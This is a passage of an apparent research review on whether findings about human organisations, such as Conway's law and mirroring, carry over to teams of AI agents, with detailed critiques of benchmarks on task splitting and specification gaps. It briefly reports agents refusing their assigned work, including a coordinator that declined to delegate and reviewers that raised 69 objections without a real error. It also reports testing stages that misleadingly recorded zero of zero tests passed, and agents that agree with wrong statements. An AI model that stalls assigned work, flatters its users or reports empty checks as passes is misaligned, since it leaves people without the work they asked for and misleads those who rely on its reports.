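| **Percentage of organisation contributing** | Size of that manager's group relative to the wider organisation |
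| **Organisational code ownership** | Share of edits from the organisation that owns it |
| **Overall organisation ownership** | Share of its editors who report to the owning manager |
| **Organisation intersection factor** | Number of organisations that each made over 10% of edits |

The researchers built a model from a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 50 times with different splits, and the results were stable. They also built models from five kinds of measure used in earlier research. In the comparison below, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

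| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisational structure** | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| **Code churn (how much the code changed)** | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| **Dependencies** | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| **Code complexity** | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| **Bugs found before release** | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| **Test coverage** | 83.8% | 54.4% |

The organisational model did best on both counts, but part of its advantage may come from ordinary information about the code. Edit frequency is one of its eight measures, and the code churn model also includes the number of edits. The test binaries came from the same release as the ones used to build the model, so the results don't show how well it would predict failures in the next version of Windows.

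None of the eight measures compares communication with dependencies. They record how many people and organisations worked on a binary and how concentrated its ownership was. A binary edited by engineers from four organisations would count as dispersed even if those engineers spoke every day. If a binary had a single owner, it would look safe even if that owner never spoke to the people whose code depended on it. Nagappan and colleagues therefore give good evidence that dispersed ownership predicts failure, but they didn't test mirroring.

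Dispersed ownership is also different from geographical distance. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Vista components whose developers worked in different places with components from teams that worked together. The difference in failures after release was negligible, and it became even less significant when they controlled for the number of developers. The two groups of components were very similar in complexity, dependencies and test coverage, so managers don't seem to have reserved the difficult ones for teams that worked together. Bird and colleagues suggest that the way Microsoft organised development may have reduced the usual problems of distance.

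The two Vista results are compatible, because developers in different cities may report to the same manager and developers in the same building may belong to different organisations. But many studies of mirroring use location as a stand-in for communication, and the second result is a reason to be cautious about doing so.

Distance did seem to matter at a carmaker. In four vehicle programmes, *In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011) found that spreading design work across more sites was associated with more delays and more design errors. The association with errors was stronger for subsystems with many connections to others. Besides the many differences between cars and operating systems, the two studies measured errors at different stages. The carmaker's errors were counted from change orders issued during design, while the Vista failures occurred after release. Distance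 could cause extra mistakes that testing then removes, which would raise the number of design errors without changing the number of failures after release.

### Prediction and cause

Only the study of the two software projects and the study of the carmaker compare mismatches with defects across a whole product. Both found a modest relationship after controlling for other factors. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to inspect one part of a system before another, but weak evidence that the part will fail. An inspector should also use records of edits or earlier failures where they are available.

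The evidence for causation is weaker because nobody assigned the communication links at random. A difficult component may need more people from more teams and also have more defects, even if everyone communicates well. Controlling for size and dependencies accounts for only some of a component's difficulty. Defects could also cause mismatched communication. Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated a file's congruence from all the change requests that affected it, which may include requests to fix its defects. If a defect brought in developers from other teams, the repair could have lowered the file's congruence.

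The two engine setbacks are the strongest evidence that missing communication can cause failures, because the researchers linked each one to a specific interface that two teams had failed to discuss. Measuring how often this happens would require changing the communication links while keeping the job and the workers the same. Companies can rarely afford to build the same product twice for that purpose, but researchers can run the same job repeatedly with the same AI agents and change only who can message whom.

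## How far findings about human organisations carry over to AI agents

Researchers can reorganise a team of agents far more easily than a company, but the mirroring hypothesis is about people. Colfer and Baldwin define mirroring in terms of ties between people and explain it by the scarcity of human attention. The findings are more likely to carry over to agents if they work under similar limits.

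### Do agents have the same reasons to mirror?

Colfer and Baldwin's explanation assumes that people can take in only so much information, that communicating takes time or effort, and that nobody knows all the dependencies in advance.

Agents have a looser limit on information than people do. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind with context windows that hold millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Some jobs that a company must divide among several people would therefore fit in one agent's context. But the paper also mentions that models use a very long context less reliably, and *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents are reliable only on shorter tasks than people can handle. A job within these limits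 may not need dividing.

Communication creates overhead for AI agents, as it does for people. Each message uses tokens, takes up space in the receiver's context and leaves things out. For example, a developer agent has to reduce what it learned about a program to a few paragraphs for the agent that tests it. The overhead grows quickly when every agent talks to every other, because three agents have 3 pairwise links and fifteen have 105. If fourteen workers talk only to an orchestrator, there are 14 links.

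Of the problems found in human organisations, incomplete knowledge of dependencies carries over best to AI agents. A larger context window doesn't reveal a dependency that nobody has written down. An orchestrator that divides a job before any worker has opened the files is in the same position as Conway's managers, who had to divide a system before anyone had designed it.

### What is different about agents

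Agents in a team often run on the same model and therefore tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". This similarity could make a missing communication link less harmful. Two billing agents that can't communicate might both store amounts in cents because the model usually does. But the similarity also makes review less useful, because a reviewer on the same model may share the author's mistake. Lattimer and colleagues add that agents tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong.

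Agents also carry little from one job to the next. According to Lattimer and colleagues, they often fail to apply what they have learned even when they have a memory system. Carrying over so little should protect them from the mirroring trap, in which companies kept communicating in ways that suited an older technology, unless someone saves and reuses outdated instructions. But some Pratt & Whitney teams found unlisted interfaces because they remembered problems with earlier engines. An agent without records of earlier runs can't find interfaces this way.

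The third difference is that a builder can change which agents communicate by editing a configuration file. Lattimer and colleagues note that builders can also roll agents back, replay a run, or copy an agent partway through to try alternatives. This makes a mismatch between links and dependencies much easier to fix than in a company. Mismatches may also be more common, because people who keep running into each other's work tend to start talking, while the links in an agent team stay as the builder set them unless the agents can choose whom to message. There is therefore little reason to expect the descriptive hypothesis, that links tend to follow dependencies, to hold for agents. The hypothesis worth testing is the normative one, that teams do worse when links and dependencies don't match.

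### The people who build agents and the agents themselves

Two organisations can shape an agent system: the people who build it and the team of agents that runs in it. *Conway's Law for AI Systems* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, focuses on the builders and argues that a company's agents come to resemble its organisation chart. For example, an agent that signs up customers coordinates badly with one that manages billing because the teams behind them don't talk. The post gives no data, though its claim directly applies Conway's argument, with the agent system as the product.

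The agents' structure can differ from that of the organisation that built them. One developer might build all four workers in the billing example, with no boundary between human teams, and still give the workers no way to message each other. Or four departments might each build a worker and agree to connect them all. To find out where a particular run is likely to fail, an investigator needs to check which agents are linked, and can't infer this from the builders' organisation, although the organisation may explain why a link is missing.

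### Evidence that agents fail like organisations

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes the most general case for applying findings about human organisations to AI agents. It argues that any group of agents pursuing a goal must solve the same problems, whether its members are people or programs. It finds that the failures in MAST's traces sort "almost perfectly" into these problems.

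That result is useful for describing agent failures in the language of organisation science, but it is weak support for mirroring. If every such group must solve these problems, almost any failure will count as a failure to solve one of them. Mirroring is also a solution to such problems, and the paper says that the workable solutions for agents "remain to be discovered". In addition, MAST has no counterpart for some of the failures that *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists among agents that keep private information and act for different people.

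Anthropic found a closer parallel using an experiment that psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts showing that the other was better were scattered among individual agents. After a discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail at this task in the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows. Being able to talk to each other did not ensure that the agents shared the facts they needed, as with the username format that one agent never passed on.

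Lattimer and colleagues used ideas from management research to design a team of agents that solves mathematical problems. Agents working on a proof tend to stick to one approach, so the researchers had the team explore alternatives first and then check each promising answer. On 23 very hard problems, independent agents solved 35%, an ordinary team of four 57% and the redesigned team 78%, all with the same model. In a separate test, ten agents worked either as one group or as several teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task, an idea organisation theorists call contingency theory. These results make research on human organisations look like a good source of hypotheses. They don't test mirroring, because the redesigned team was meant to keep ideas varied and the researchers didn't match the links between its agents to dependencies in the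 work.

### One job, four architectures

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the company Wander, tried to test the parallel directly. The preprint *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026) compares a single agent with a hierarchy, a stigmergic team and a pipeline. McEntire explains in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI* that each had to build the back end of an application from seven services, with the same model, a $50 budget and a scoring rubric fixed in advance. In the hierarchy, a coordinator divided the job among workers. In the stigmergic team, eight agents worked simultaneously, coordinating only through shared files. The pipeline copied a corporate software department, with separate stages for planning, design, review, coding and testing, and had six safeguards against problems such as endless arguments over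 trivia.

The scores below come from the trade magazine GEN, and the explanations from the interview.

| Architecture | Score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 100% (28 of 28) | – |
| **Hierarchy** | 64% | The coordinator declined to delegate because it expected problems at the interfaces |
| **Stigmergic team** | 32% | The services had incompatible interfaces at every boundary |
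| **Pipeline** | 0% | The agents went through five planning stages and wrote no code |

The stigmergic result is the most relevant to mirroring because the agents built connected services at the same time without talking to each other, and the failures occurred where the services connected. The hierarchy's score of 64% is harder to interpret. Its coordinator refused to delegate, so the system wasn't working as a hierarchy, and the score is little evidence of how well delegation works.

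The sample is also very small. GEN reports that McEntire set 28 programming tasks, and McEntire gives the same number in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*. But the interview describes a single task, so 28 is more likely to be the number of points on the rubric. McEntire doesn't mention repeating the runs in the interview, and if each architecture ran only once, luck or a bug could explain much of the difference. The accounts of the pipeline also disagree. In McEntire's article it spent its whole $50 budget on planning, while in the interview it spent $1.90. If the lower figure is right, the four architectures had equal budgets but did very unequal amounts of work.

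Some of McEntire's most striking examples come from pipeline runs outside the main comparison. In one, reviewers rejected code four times and raised 69 objections without identifying a verifiable error. Nine testing stages reported that zero out of zero tests had passed. These are real failures of review, but they can't explain the pipeline's score of zero in the main comparison, where it had no code to review.

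McEntire's explanation for all this is that each stage loses information that later stages can't recover. The argument uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose X is the original request, Y is a summary of it, and Z is what a worker produces from the summary. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The worker's output can't reflect more of the request than the summary did. The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the worker sees nothing except the summary. A builder can escape the limit by giving every worker the original request. McEntire also estimates that the hierarchy lost about 74% of the specification's intent and the single agent only 14%. These estimates come from a model calibrated on the experimental data, so they don't confirm the experiment independently.

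The preprint also reports that the share of effort spent on coordination rises from 25.5% with three agents to 69.4% with fifteen, and that this share is exactly the same whatever the model's capability. Token counts from real runs would differ at least slightly between models, so these figures probably come from a formula for coordination overhead.

A second benchmark, released by the same publisher three days after the preprint, gave a different result. In *Pact Benchmark* (2026), a multi-agent system passed all 212 test cases for five problems from a world programming final. A single agent on the same model passed 167 on its first try and 196 with retries. The 16-case gap between the team and the agent with retries came entirely from one problem. *Pact Benchmark* attributes the team's success on that problem to the mathematical analysis it had to do before coding, so the gain may have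 little to do with having several agents.

McEntire built the winning system, Pact, and so has an interest in the result. Pact fixes the interfaces between components and writes tests for them before any agent starts coding. The *Pact* project page recommends a single agent for any job that one agent can finish in one pass. McEntire's results suggest that dividing a small job is risky when nobody has settled the interfaces. They don't show that single agents are better in general. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) study that question with 260 configurations in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

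### Should agents copy human organisations?

Wang and colleagues think builders of multi-agent systems are wrong to imitate companies. Their main example is a team like ChatDev, in which agents act as product manager, developer and tester. A user sends a vague request, and the product manager invents details to fill it out. In a company, a developer might remember that the firm had rejected a similar feature last year and object. An agent has no such memory, so it builds what the specification describes. The tester then confirms that the program matches the specification, and the result is wrong even though every step succeeded. They call such a team a "phantom bureaucracy", because it has the positions of a human organisation without the shared history that makes them work.

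According to one argument, the case for modular code does not carry over from people to AI agents. Hiding the inside of one component from people who work on another saves their limited attention. On this view, an agent could read both components, so hiding one only deprives it of information and forces it to guess.

Wang and colleagues would replace roles and hidden components with a form of stigmergy. All of the code would be visible, and each module would carry a score for how risky it is to change:

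V = αD + βω

D is the number of other parts that depend on the module, ω reflects how often it has changed, and α and β are weights. Agents would avoid changing modules with high scores. The paper illustrates the idea with imagined cases and reports no experiment. McEntire's stigmergic team did badly, but its agents had no such scores, so that is only slight evidence against the proposal. A bigger problem is that D can count only known dependencies, so a module with many latent ones would look safe.

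This criticism only partly undermines mirroring. Wang and colleagues object to job titles and walls between components, but they still expect trouble where an agent can't see something its work depends on. If they are right, the findings about dependencies carry over to AI agents, but the usual human remedy of dividing people into departments does not.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, has more data, with over 20,000 task runs on eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison is between four ways of coordinating:

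| Method | How it works | Quality in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Sequential** | Agents take turns in a fixed order, read all the finished work so far and choose their own roles | 0.724 |
| **Coordinator** | One agent assigns roles, and the others then work in parallel | 0.640 |
| **Broadcast** | Agents announce what they intend to do, then all decide | 0.510 |
| **Shared** | Agents see a history of roles from earlier tasks and decide at the same time | 0.503 |

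Quality is scored from 0.25 to 1. The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and fairly weak model. In a larger test with 16 agents, the sequential method beat the coordinator by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% on two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina concludes that builders should stop assigning roles. But the sequential method differs from the coordinator in two ways. Its agents choose their roles, and they also read each other's finished work, which the coordinator's workers can't do while they run in parallel. Another of Dochkina's tests partly separates these two differences by comparing chosen roles with fixed roles in teams of eight. Choosing roles improved quality by 3.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reduced it by 9.6% on GLM-5. Yet GLM-5 gained about as much as DeepSeek from the sequential method, so its gain probably came from seeing earlier work rather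 than from choosing roles.

That reading supports mirroring. The tasks in the larger test had phases that depended on earlier phases, and the sequential method gave agents a channel through which they could coordinate those phases. The evidence is limited because Dochkina used artificially generated tasks and had other language models grade the answers. A grader may reward a plan that reads well even if its parts would not work together.

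In a third study, *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) had MetaGPT's agents follow three complete working methods that human developers use. In Waterfall, each phase finishes before the next begins. The V-Model pairs each development phase with a testing phase. Agile teams work in short cycles and revise as they go. The researchers ran 11 small software projects with each method on four language models, for a total of 132 runs.

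Ha and colleagues found that Waterfall was the most efficient, the V-Model produced the most verbose code, and Agile produced the best code but used more computation. Human teams face a similar trade-off, and Agile's advantage would be expected if revising work exposes dependencies that the original plan missed. But the study ran each combination only once and had no single-agent baseline. It also counted bugs without relating them to the links between agents, so the extra computation alone could explain Agile's better code.

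### Four predictions for agent teams

The limits that agents share with people lead to four predictions, each of which researchers can test by changing an agent team and rerunning the same job.

If mirroring carries over to AI agents, failures should cluster at dependencies that have no communication channel. Researchers could test this by removing one link from a team that works well and checking whether new errors appear more often at the dependency the link served than elsewhere in the job. Agents on the same model often make the same choices, so the effect should be weaker where the model has an obvious default and stronger where several answers are equally reasonable, as with storing prices in dollars or cents. If the new errors are no more common at the dependency that lost its link than elsewhere, mirroring is a poor guide to agent failures.

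A team that commits early to a division of work should fail on latent dependencies. Researchers could test this by planting a dependency that the instructions don't mention and that a worker can see only after opening the files, then comparing a team that must keep its original division with one that can divide the work again. Systems like Pact suit this test because their interface tests can check only what whoever wrote the interface thought of. If the fixed team handled planted dependencies as well as the flexible one, that would count against the prediction.

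A shared artefact, such as a folder of code, should be enough only when the tasks are independent. Anthropic's experiments fit this so far. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. The team of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, and in the parts of the code that independent agents had also searched, it did about as well per token as they did. When agents had to build a game together, older models abandoned much of their work because their changes conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Assigning the agents roles or making one of them chief executive made little difference.

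Anthropic's newest model in that test, Sonnet 5, did share files and combine most of its changes, so the prediction may become less accurate as models improve. Dochkina's sequential teams also suggest an exception. If agents take turns, a shared artefact may be enough for dependent tasks, because each agent can read what the last one decided. A fair test would therefore have agents work on dependent parts at the same time and communicate only through the shared folder.

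Finally, if the finding about partial mirroring carries over to agents, the agent that integrates the parts should need to know more about the whole job than the parts reveal. Researchers could test this by saving the workers' outputs from one run and replaying only the last step, first with an orchestrator that sees short summaries and then with one that sees the original request and the full outputs. The second orchestrator should catch more conflicts between the parts. But it will also have a much longer context, and if that makes it miss as many conflicts as the first, the human remedy of giving the integrator more information doesn't carry over.

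## How splitting a task creates specification gaps

When an orchestrator splits a task, it also decides what to tell each worker. If the parts have to agree on something that no worker's instructions specify, the task has a specification gap.

### A gap in the billing job

In the billing job, the orchestrator reads the request to support other currencies and writes a brief for each of the four workers. Each brief is clear, but none specifies how the database should store an amount.

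The schema worker chooses to store amounts in whole cents to avoid rounding errors, so an invoice for 12.50 dollars becomes 1,250. The API worker assumes amounts are in decimal dollars and tests its code against its own stand-in database, which holds 12.50. Both workers' tests pass. When the orchestrator joins the parts, the API reads 1,250 from the real database and bills the customer 1,250 dollars.

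The user's request left the choice open, and splitting the task allowed two agents to make it differently. A single agent given the same request would have made the choice once and then written the API while able to see the schema.

One extra sentence may not close the gap. A rule that all amounts are in cents works for dollars but not for yen, which has no smaller unit in use. An API that divides every stored amount by 100 would turn 1,250 yen into 12.50. The orchestrator can prevent this only if it accounts for yen before it writes the briefs, so the error is a small example of premature modularization.

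### Whether workers' defaults agree

Workers can do without the missing instruction if they happen to make the choice it would have specified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out, using 60 requirements for three tasks, such as planning a trip or explaining code. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, and the yen rule is one of those.

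A model's behaviour also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was unstated than when it was stated. This is a problem for agent teams because every worker gets a different brief, so two workers on the same model may still have different defaults for an unstated requirement. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old, and newer ones probably guess unstated requirements better. The study also checked outputs against a requirement and did not compare two agents with each other.

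Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models multiple-choice questions where the goal was to pick the same answer as another player without communicating. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models in a mixed group did. More reasoning did not help, and when one model reasoned at length, it often picked the first option in a shuffled list. Using a single model for the whole team should therefore close some specification gaps, but telling the workers to reason more may not close the rest.

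An orchestrator can't simply specify everything, either. Yang and colleagues found that models followed each instruction less reliably as the prompt grew to 19 requirements, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Current models can probably handle more requirements, but it still makes sense to specify first the decisions that several parts of the task share.

### Code that works alone and fails when joined

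Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark for this kind of failure. In their opening example, one agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping a copy of each price, and changes the existing update function to delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes straight to the database. After the merge, when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the software still returns 100.

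The researchers counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone but failed with both. For one set of tasks, they changed 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework, by renaming the function, adding a required input or altering what it returned. Without being told of the change, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the function, and the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) recovered.

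This is close to a test of the first prediction, that failures cluster at dependencies with no communication channel, because the researchers varied only whether the agent learned about the other change. However, they designed the tasks to break without that information, and the message was complete and accurate. In 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes, they found one such failure. Reviewers had already accepted those changes, and their review had probably removed most conflicts. The experiment shows that a gap can cause a failure and that a message can prevent it, but neither figure measures how common such failures are in everyday work.

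### Four levels of specification

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) varied how much information the instructions contained. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python class, which combines data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. One class stores students' grades. A method called the constructor sets up the data that the other methods share.

Two agents on Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the methods. They could not communicate or see the constructor. One agent had instructions to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, which store each entry under a label, so that their choices would conflict. A program then pasted the methods together and ran the tests. As a baseline, a single agent that could see the constructor wrote every method, with no instruction to prefer either structure.

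| Level | What the instructions contained | Single agent | Split agents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | Full descriptions, including the data structures, with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| **L1** | The same descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| **L2** | Short descriptions that leave out the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| **L3** | Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

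The percentages are the share of tests passed. Less detail lowered both arrangements' scores by about 33 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. The split agents lost a larger proportion of their passing tests, 58% compared with 37% for the single agent. But the gap was already large at L0, where the descriptions name the data structures, which suggests that missing detail is not the main reason split agents do worse.

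A further experiment on 50 tasks tested for the other causes by hiding the constructor from some single agents and showing it to some split agents. The scores are averages over the four levels.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| **Split agents** | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's score by 11.2 points and the split agents' score by 15.3, a loss Chacón Sartori calls information asymmetry. Splitting the work lowered the score by 15.7 points when the constructor was visible and by 19.8 when it was hidden. This second loss is the coordination cost. On these figures, coordination accounts for somewhat more of the gap than hidden information does.

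The estimate of the coordination cost is probably too high, though, because the split agents kept their opposing instructions throughout. When the constructor was visible and set up a dictionary, one agent was told both to leave it unchanged and to store data as lists. The single agent never faced that contradiction. Chacón Sartori argues that the 15.7-point loss shows the injected biases did not create the gap, but the biases were still active in that experiment, and ruling them out would require testing split agents without them.

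Pasting the methods together also gives a worse result than most real teams would get, because their orchestrator would run the code and see it crash. Some failures had nothing to do with lists and dictionaries. In the published output for the student-grades class, one agent wrote a method with two inputs although its instructions listed three, so a correct call to it would have failed whatever the other agent did.

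Three repeat runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave gaps of 25.5 to 38.8 points. The effect is repeatable under these conditions, but both models are from the same company and well behind current ones.

### Detecting conflicts before the parts are joined

The study also tested a conflict detector that needs no language model. It converts each agent's code into an abstract syntax tree, a structured outline of the program, and compares the two trees. It might report that one agent set up the student records as a list and the other as a dictionary.

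At L3, the split agents failed 29 of the 30 tasks that the detector flagged, where failing a task means passing under half its tests. At L0, they failed only 10 of the 23 flagged tasks. Chacón Sartori concludes that the detector is most reliable where specifications are weakest, but most of the improvement comes from the higher failure rate at L3. The agents failed 43 of the 51 tasks there, so flagging every task would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 35% at L0.

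The detector also missed about a third of the failures at L3. It can't detect when two agents both use dictionaries but label the entries differently. It would also miss the confusion between dollars and cents if both billing workers stored amounts as ordinary numbers.

### Repairing the parts or writing them again

In the recovery experiment, two biased agents wrote drafts for 53 tasks, given only names and inputs (L3). A third agent then merged the drafts with varying amounts of help.

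| What the merging agent had besides the drafts | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| **L3 instructions** | 52.7% |
| **L3 instructions and a conflict report** | 52.7% |
| **Full specification** | 88.9% |
| **Full specification and a conflict report** | 82.3% |

The conflict reports did not help. A report that one agent used a list and the other a dictionary does not show which one the tests require. On the student-grades task, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests without the report and 2 with it.

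Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is enough to recover from a failed integration. But a single agent given the same specification and no drafts scored 88.3%, almost the same as the merging agent. At L3, the merging agent's 52.7% was also close to the single agent's 55.8% in the main experiment. The merging agent may have ignored the drafts and written the class from scratch. The study had no test that could rule this out, such as measuring how much of the drafts remained in the merged code.

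The size of the recovery is also uncertain. The pasted-together drafts passed 0% of tests in this experiment and 24.6% in the main one, although the agents had the same level of instructions in both.

It makes sense not to split a class this small, because if the merging agent needs the full specification and can do the whole job with it, the two workers added only overhead. These tasks don't show what happens when a job is too large for one agent to redo, which is the more important question. The fourth prediction, which extends partial mirroring to agents, is that whoever integrates the parts needs to know more than the parts reveal. The results fit this prediction but support it only weakly, because an agent that rewrites the parts isn't integrating them.

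### Gaps in teams without injected biases

Agents can produce incompatible work even when no one tells them to disagree. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software and let them message each other. Teams using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Messaging reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. The researchers chose overlapping features, so the tasks were harder to divide than most.

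The gaps look much rarer in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of three commercial coding tools whose main agents decide when to delegate. The researchers read 1,062 runs and labelled 804 instances of coordination failure. Only 5 were missing agreements between workers about an interface, 23 were incomplete briefs, and 16 were work that nobody owned. Another 213 were workers writing to the same files at the same time.

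One of the five missing agreements closely resembles the billing example. One worker wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, but the worker writing the tests expected text such as "755". The first joint test run produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the two versions.

Such repairs can take up much of a team's effort. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that built 104 Python libraries and coordinated through ordinary messages. The agents used 22.2% of their tokens on rework caused by incompatible decisions at module boundaries. This figure relies on a language model to label the work, and the teams differ from those that Li and colleagues examined. Still, the two findings are compatible if teams can repair most gaps but use many tokens doing so. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) similarly reports that giving files to different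 agents cost 60% more than working in sequence and raised the pass rate by only 3.2%, because files written at the same time often used mismatched types for the data they exchanged.

An obvious remedy is to agree on the interfaces before writing code. In the system that Xue and colleagues built, workers declare what their modules will provide, and software compares the finished code with the declarations. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, adding these declarations to a team that already shared its findings reduced token use by 13.2%. But code broke a declared interface in 54% of tasks, and workers revised an interface that others depended on in 62%. The frequent revisions suggest that the first agreement often leaves something out, which fits the second prediction, about committing early to a division of work.

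Some gaps involve dependencies that no declared interface covers. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), a main agent on GPT-5.6 Sol led a team building an interpreter for the programming language Lua. It wrote the core itself and gave each of nine standard libraries to a separate worker. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions are currently running, but no agent provided it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests needed that record. Each arrangement was run only once, but the result is a clear example of a dependency that became visible only when the parts were combined.

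Gaps like this don't make splitting harmful overall. Lyu and colleagues found that teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more tests than single agents on randomly chosen tasks, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. On hard tasks, the teams' average advantage shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because the single agent had become better at checking its own work.

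### What splitting gains

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models mathematically what a team gains from splitting a job. The model treats a job as a set of N findings, such as facts from a search or test results. Yield is the expected number of findings that reach the agent at the top, usually the orchestrator. Root integrity is the probability that nothing wrong enters that agent's context.

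An agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ is how quickly the chance falls as more items compete for attention. A single agent that handles everything therefore has a yield of C × N^(1−δ). In a team with k tiers, each agent receives only b = N^(1/k) items, but a finding has to survive k summaries. Since b^k = N, the yield is

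Y = C^k × N^(1−δ)

The total loss from crowding is the same in both cases, because smaller contexts lose less at each step but there are more steps. Each extra tier then multiplies the yield by C again. Since C can't exceed 1, splitting never raises the yield in this model.

From 600 records of a research agent at work, He estimates δ at 0.34 and C at 0.571. Each extra tier also needs another set of briefs, and a worker has an estimated 0.939 chance of understanding its brief. By these estimates, the team delivers about 54% as much with each added tier as it would without it.

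Adding tiers improves integrity because fewer items enter the top agent's context. If each of those items is wrong with probability ε, the chance that none is wrong is (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). The table applies the formulas to a job with 100 findings and an error rate of 2%.

| Tiers | Expected findings delivered | Chance of no error at the top | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (single agent)** | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
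| **2** | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| **3** | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

He chooses the number of tiers with the highest product, which is two here and only three for a job with 10,000 findings.

Splitting a task protects the orchestrator from errors only to the extent that workers filter them out. The integrity gain assumes, generously, that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding is. If workers pass on every error, the ten summaries contain all the errors in the 100 findings, and the chance that the orchestrator's context is error-free falls back to 13%.

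The loss estimates are also rough. He measured C by checking whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next step, so a result the agent had no use for counts as lost. The figure for briefs comes from MAST's category of inter-agent misalignment, whose largest failure mode can occur with a single agent, so the figure probably makes briefing look less reliable than it is.

The model counts each finding separately, so it can't represent a contradiction between two findings. An orchestrator can notice that the schema worker chose cents and the API worker chose decimals only if both choices reach it. If each choice independently had a 57% chance of reaching it, both would arrive about a third of the time. This is a reason to expect the fourth prediction to hold, that an integrator that sees full outputs will catch more conflicts. The integrity term is a reason to expect the opposite, since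 full outputs also bring more errors into the integrator's context.

Splitting can also save money on large jobs, because a single agent's cost grows faster than the number of findings. But He calculates that, for the same spending, two tiers deliver more than one agent only above about 403 findings. The median coding session in the data collected only 22 results with Claude Code and 40 with OpenAI's Codex.

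Only 7.8% of those sessions involved any delegation. It happened mostly in the early rounds, and each doubling of the material already collected lowered the odds of delegating by about 3%. Li and colleagues found that the first worker began at a median of 4% of the way through a run in Codex, 22% in Claude Code and 26% in Kimi Code. An orchestrator that delegates after 4% of a run has had little chance to identify what the parts must agree on. Making the same tool delegate early in some runs and late in others would show whether waiting reduces the number of gaps.

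## How assumptions go unchecked at handoffs and reviews

When two workers fill a specification gap differently, their parts conflict, and a joint test may expose the problem. But if every worker makes the same guess, the parts fit together and the guess can reach the user unnoticed. The guess is then an unchecked assumption, something one agent supposed and later agents treat as established without testing it.

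### A rounding rule in the billing job

Suppose the schema worker stores amounts in whole cents. A 5% discount on a $2.50 item is 12.5 cents, so the system needs a rule for half cents, and the user's request doesn't give one. The schema worker guesses that half cents round up. Its summary states the rule but leaves out that it was a guess, and the orchestrator passes the summary on. The API worker uses the rule to calculate invoices, and the tests worker writes a test that expects a discount of 13 cents. A reviewer approves the work because the schema, code and tests agree. But the company's accountants round half cents to the nearest even cent, so the discount should be 12 cents.

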